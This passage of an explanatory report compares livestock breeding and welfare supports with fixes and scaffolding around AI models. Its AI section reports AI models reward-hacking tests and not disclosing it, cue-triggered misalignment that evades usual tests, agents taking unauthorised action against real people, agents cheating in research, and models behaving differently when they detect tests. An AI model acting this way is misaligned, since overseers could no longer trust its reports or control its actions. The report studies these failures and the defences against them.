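Better housing prevents more than half of the lameness in the fast-growing birds, so the government would be right that conditions matter a lot. The charity would also be right that the breed matters, because a gap of five percentage points remains in the best barn. Paragraph 29 concerns that gap, but it is unclear how large the gap must be for the ban to apply. In the charity's own account, *What does the result of our court case against the Government actually mean?*, Gifford (2025) quotes one judge's view that the ban should not apply if only an insignificant proportion of a breed suffers.

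The Court of Appeal didn't decide whether fast-growing broilers fail the test, because the two sides disputed the science and judicial review is a poor way to settle it. Gifford quotes another judge as saying that if fast-growing birds have more heart disease and leg disorders than slow-growing ones, better conditions probably could not prevent this. That would make keeping them illegal, but the judge stressed that this conclusion was conditional.

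The charity has since tried to get the law enforced. FarmingUK's *Charity sends 1,600 farmers legal warnings over fast-growing chickens* describes letters to more than 1,600 poultry farmers. In December 2026, *Bred to suffer* (Bowles, 2026) reported complaints to five local authorities, which can prosecute. Bowles, a solicitor at the firm that submitted the complaints for the charity, writes that investigators found some of the problems on farms where the general environment raised no significant concerns. That is relevant evidence, but a court would still need to know how slower-growing birds do in similar barns.

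The Court of Appeal's test may fit the broilers' parents even better. Free feeding makes them ill and rationing leaves them hungry, so there may be no way to feed them without harming them. The 2004 case about rationing left this point undecided.

### Cooling, rationing and surgery

The arguments for and against dependence suggest four questions to ask about any kind of support.

| | Cooling | Rationing broiler parents | Planned caesareans in Belgian Blues |
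|---|---|---|---|
| Does it restore welfare? | Partly | No, the birds are hungry | Largely for the calf, less so for the cow |
| How reliable is it? | Less so in humid heat or a power cut | Very | Fairly, with a vet nearby |
| Who else pays? | Other users of power and water, a little | Hardly anyone | Hardly anyone |
| Does a genetic remedy exist? | A partial, slow one | Yes, at some cost in growth or eggs | Yes, at some cost in muscle |

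Dependence on cooling is the easiest kind to accept, at least for cows in open sheds. Even hardy cows would benefit from fans on a hot day, and farmers can use fans while breeders select for heat tolerance. The same dependence is harder to defend in a closed broiler house, where a power cut can kill the flock.

Rationing is reliable and does little harm to others, but neither helps the hen, because following the ration keeps her hungry. Breeders already have birds that need less feed restriction, so the main defence of rationing is that switching to those birds would make chicken more expensive.

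Planned caesareans are harder to judge, because the calves do well and most cows seem to recover quickly. But farmers could get some of the extra muscle by crossbreeding, which needs only enough purebred births to supply the bulls. It is hard to see what justifies the other purebred births.

### Disagreements that facts would not settle

Suppose a painless caesarean with no lasting effects were always available. Rollin's rule would then give no grounds for objecting to a breed that needed the operation. *Beyond Welfare* would still give breeders a reason to avoid such a breed, though cheaper meat or less farmland might outweigh that reason. The two sides disagree about whether losing a natural ability matters when the animal doesn't suffer, so better data on recovery after surgery would not settle the question.

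People can also agree on the size of a risk but disagree about whether to take it. If one flock in 500 dies in a ventilation failure, average mortality rises only slightly, and some people may accept that. Others may think farmers should not keep animals whose lives depend on a fan, however rarely it fails.

The hardest disagreement is over whether benefits to some can justify harm to others. Broilers far outnumber their parents, so a small saving on each broiler can add up to more than the cost of feeding a parent hen properly. Someone who weighs total benefits against total harms might accept the hen's hunger for that reason, especially if the saving also spares land, but someone who thinks each animal has its own claim to decent treatment would not, even if the saving were ten times as large.

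## Patches and scaffolding around AI systems

AI developers also have to choose between correcting a weakness and working around it. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, gets its abilities from training, in which software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to raise its score on some measure. Training can also produce unwanted behaviour, much as selecting cows for milk yield can make mastitis more common. The developer can then add something that prevents the behaviour from appearing but leaves its cause in place. The comparison with livestock is this report's own, and it doesn't hold in every respect.

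A patch is an addition that stops one observed failure. Scaffolding is all the software, prompts and filters around a model that support or restrain it.

### A ban on goblins

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a harmless case of this. While training a "Nerdy" personality for its models, it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures" (quoted in PC Gamer), and the models began to mention goblins far too often.

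OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins even more than the previous model, although it never had the Nerdy personality. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction not to mention goblins. According to Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins*, the instruction also covered gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

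Removing the reward repaired the problem that the instruction had only patched. The patch was still sensible, because adding a few lines of text is much easier than retraining a model. OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without the instruction, so users could see how the model behaved.

### Prompts, filters, training and tools

The goblin ban was part of a system prompt, the text a developer puts before every conversation. A developer can also add a filter, or classifier, which checks requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The filter leaves the model as capable of harm as before. If the developer counts only the harmful answers that reach users, improvements to the filter will look like improvements to the model, just as hormone programmes can make a cow's records overstate her fertility.

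Corrective training changes the model itself, so it is closer to breeding than to husbandry. But if the training examples are too narrow, the model may improve only in situations that resemble them.

Other software gives a model tools, such as a web browser, or a memory of earlier work. The software that runs a model on a task is called a harness. A harness often lets the model do more, and it doesn't necessarily hide a fault in the model.

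In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warned about a kind of patching they called correction cascades. A team has a model that solves one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a small second model to correct the first model's output. It may later add a third. Suppose the first model predicts delivery times that are 10 minutes too long, and the second subtracts 10 minutes. If someone then fixes the first model, every prediction will be 10 minutes too short. The paper's term for this is an improvement deadlock, because improving one part makes the whole system worse.

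Sculley and colleagues recommended building the correction into the original model or taking on the extra work of a separate model for the new problem. They accepted some shortcuts, comparing them to debt, which can be worth taking on as long as someone keeps paying it down.

### Good behaviour in the usual tests

Reward hacking is a serious defect in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that checks its code. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for this kind of cheating had attempted it. The models did not reliably disclose these attempts when asked.

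In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that reward hacking in production training could make a model misaligned in other situations too, so that it acted against its developers' intentions. Safety training on chat-style prompts then produced good behaviour in chat-style tests, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps.

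Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied the same pattern in smaller experiments. They built on an earlier finding that models given extra training on insecure computer code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. They tried several proposed remedies, then asked each model eight questions unrelated to code, both in their usual form and with a cue that resembled the training data, such as a request to format the answer as code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

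| Remedy | Model | Usual questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix the insecure code (20%) with ordinary chats (80%) | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Train on insecure code, then on 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41% |
| Have the user ask for insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1% |

The two remedies look equally good on the usual questions but differ greatly when the prompt contains a cue. Mixing ordinary chats into the training data mostly hid the misalignment. GPT-4o still gave 25% misaligned answers with a cue when 90% of its training mixture was insecure code. Training on ordinary chats afterwards seems to have removed most of the misalignment.

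The cue does not have to involve code. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a training instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. The model may then learn to misbehave only when told to, without becoming worse in general. Dubiński and colleagues report that this substantially reduced misalignment in Anthropic's study, and that Anthropic has used it in production training. In their own experiments it also worked on the usual test questions, but some innocent instructions could bring the behaviour back.

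In one case, researchers trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models gave Hitler as their name in 31% of answers to a test question. With inoculation, most models gave the name in at most 1% of answers, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put the training instruction back. Even an instruction to do the opposite produced the name in a substantial share of answers. A differently worded inoculation worked much better, and only instructions very close to the original brought the name back. The results also improved when GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's.

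These experiments used deliberately harmful training data, so the misalignment rates are a poor guide to those in commercial models. The remedies often reduced misalignment even when a cue was present, and Dubiński and colleagues think they may still be worth using. But a developer could mistake a clean result on the usual tests for proof that the problem is gone.

Tests can easily miss harmful behavior that is triggered by a rare cue. Suppose one request in 1,000 contains a certain cue, and a model gives harmful answers to 20% of those requests and to no others. A test with 1,000 random requests would find no harmful answers about 82% of the time, but in a million real requests the model would give about 200 harmful answers. A developer who relies on such a test is in the same position as a pig breeder who looks for disease resistance in a herd with no disease.

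### One model with different support

Testing the same model with and without support is the clearest way to see what the support contributes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports results from running OpenAI's model in two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations.

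| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter raised Astra's scores by letting it use its earlier reasoning, much as better feed lets a high-yielding cow produce more milk. The higher scores do not mean that the adapter conceals a defect, since a person playing the games also remembers their train of thought between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

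But the support does hide some differences. Reasoning effort matters a lot with the Standard harness, but seems hardly to matter with the Provider Adapter because every setting scores close to 100%. Which result is more useful depends on how people will run the model. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and thinks a future system with human-level general ability should be able to solve the games with that harness.

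Comparisons between models are misleading when the harness changes too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. This is like comparing the 2001 broilers on modern feed with the 1957 broilers on old feed. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

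AISI removes support for a different reason. It wants to find out what models could do in the hands of a capable attacker. Companies normally release their strongest models with classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking. For the tests behind its 2026 report on unsanctioned agent behaviour, AISI had these classifiers switched off and gave the models internet access. AISI stresses that the public doesn't get the models in this form. The tests can show what might happen if the classifiers failed, but not how often a released model would cause harm. To measure how much the classifiers help, testers would have to run the same tasks with them on.

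During this testing, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks its model could attack but did not explain how the model could use the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. The incident is therefore evidence of risky behaviour under unclear instructions, and switching off the classifiers did not by itself cause it.

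### Has the underlying problem gone?

OpenAI's system card for Astra describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and attributes this to changes throughout training, from the data to the grading of answers. But Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated an earlier incident with OpenAI's agents, as saying that the drop in several specific behaviours to almost zero suggested "whack-a-mole / papering over specific problems".

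The fall in the rates can't settle this alone, because a thorough repair would also bring them close to zero. A new kind of test is more informative. AISI simulated events like those in its incident, and according to its September 2026 summary, Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That fits Greenblatt's suspicion, but Astra is also more capable, so it may have pursued attacks that the earlier models could not manage.

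Other research shows that corrective training can do more than cover up a symptom. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to look for training methods against ten failures, including deception, flattery and the invention of facts. The agents worked on small models and could not copy answers from stronger ones. For each failure they tried to improve scores on three to five tests at once. The score on each test was

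$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

and the researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root. Suppose a method closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third. An ordinary average would give it 40%, but the geometric mean gives it zero. A method therefore had to work on every test, whereas a breeding index can rise while one of its traits gets worse.

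The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a test the agents had not seen. In simulated conversations of up to five turns, these methods reduced nearly all of the failures, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not generalise. Correction can therefore change a model's behaviour well beyond the cases its developers used, but it may need to be broad to do so.

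Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is weaker evidence because Sonnet 5 had been optimising the score on the same kind of audit.

The researchers acknowledge that their tests only approximate behaviour in real use, and they did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. The tests might also miss a problem that appears only with a rare cue. Some of the agents also cheated. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but none of these became a reported result.

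The method depends on having good tests for a known failure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research involves questions whose answers people can't easily check. Automated researchers could then make errors that nobody notices, leaving developers confident in a model that is still misaligned.

### The case for several layers

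Developers cannot be sure they have found every defect, so it makes sense to keep filters and monitoring even around a well-trained model. OpenAI says its plan for Astra relies first on a high standard of alignment, with rapid detection and containment of harmful actions as a second layer. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI began reviewing its tests after its incident so that containment would not depend on a model staying within its limits.

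Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000, a filter stops 95% of these attempts, and a monitor working alone would stop 90% of them. If the monitor does equally well on the attempts that the filter misses, harm gets through in one task in 200,000. If it misses all of those, harm gets through in one task in 20,000, the same rate as with the filter alone.

A developer who keeps the patches and scaffolding can still measure and improve the model underneath, but needs records of what the model attempted as well as what these layers let through.

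### Where the analogy breaks down

A developer can retrain a model or go back to an earlier version more easily than breeders can restore last decade's cows, even with the help of frozen semen. Each method in Chen and colleagues' experiments took only about 30 minutes of training. Large models take far longer to train, which is why OpenAI needed its goblin instruction, but a developer still doesn't have to wait for a new generation to grow up and breed. Repairs may not last, however. AISI found that filtering the training data of openly available protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

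Support is also much easier to remove when testing an AI system than when testing livestock. A researcher can run identical copies of a model with and without a filter, and do the same with an older version. A breeder would need a control line and years of records, and some of the animals would suffer when the support stopped.

Models are harder to test than animals in one respect, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, while a cow's milk yield doesn't depend on whether she knows someone is recording it. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise tests, because training could otherwise have improved the scores by teaching the model when to behave well.
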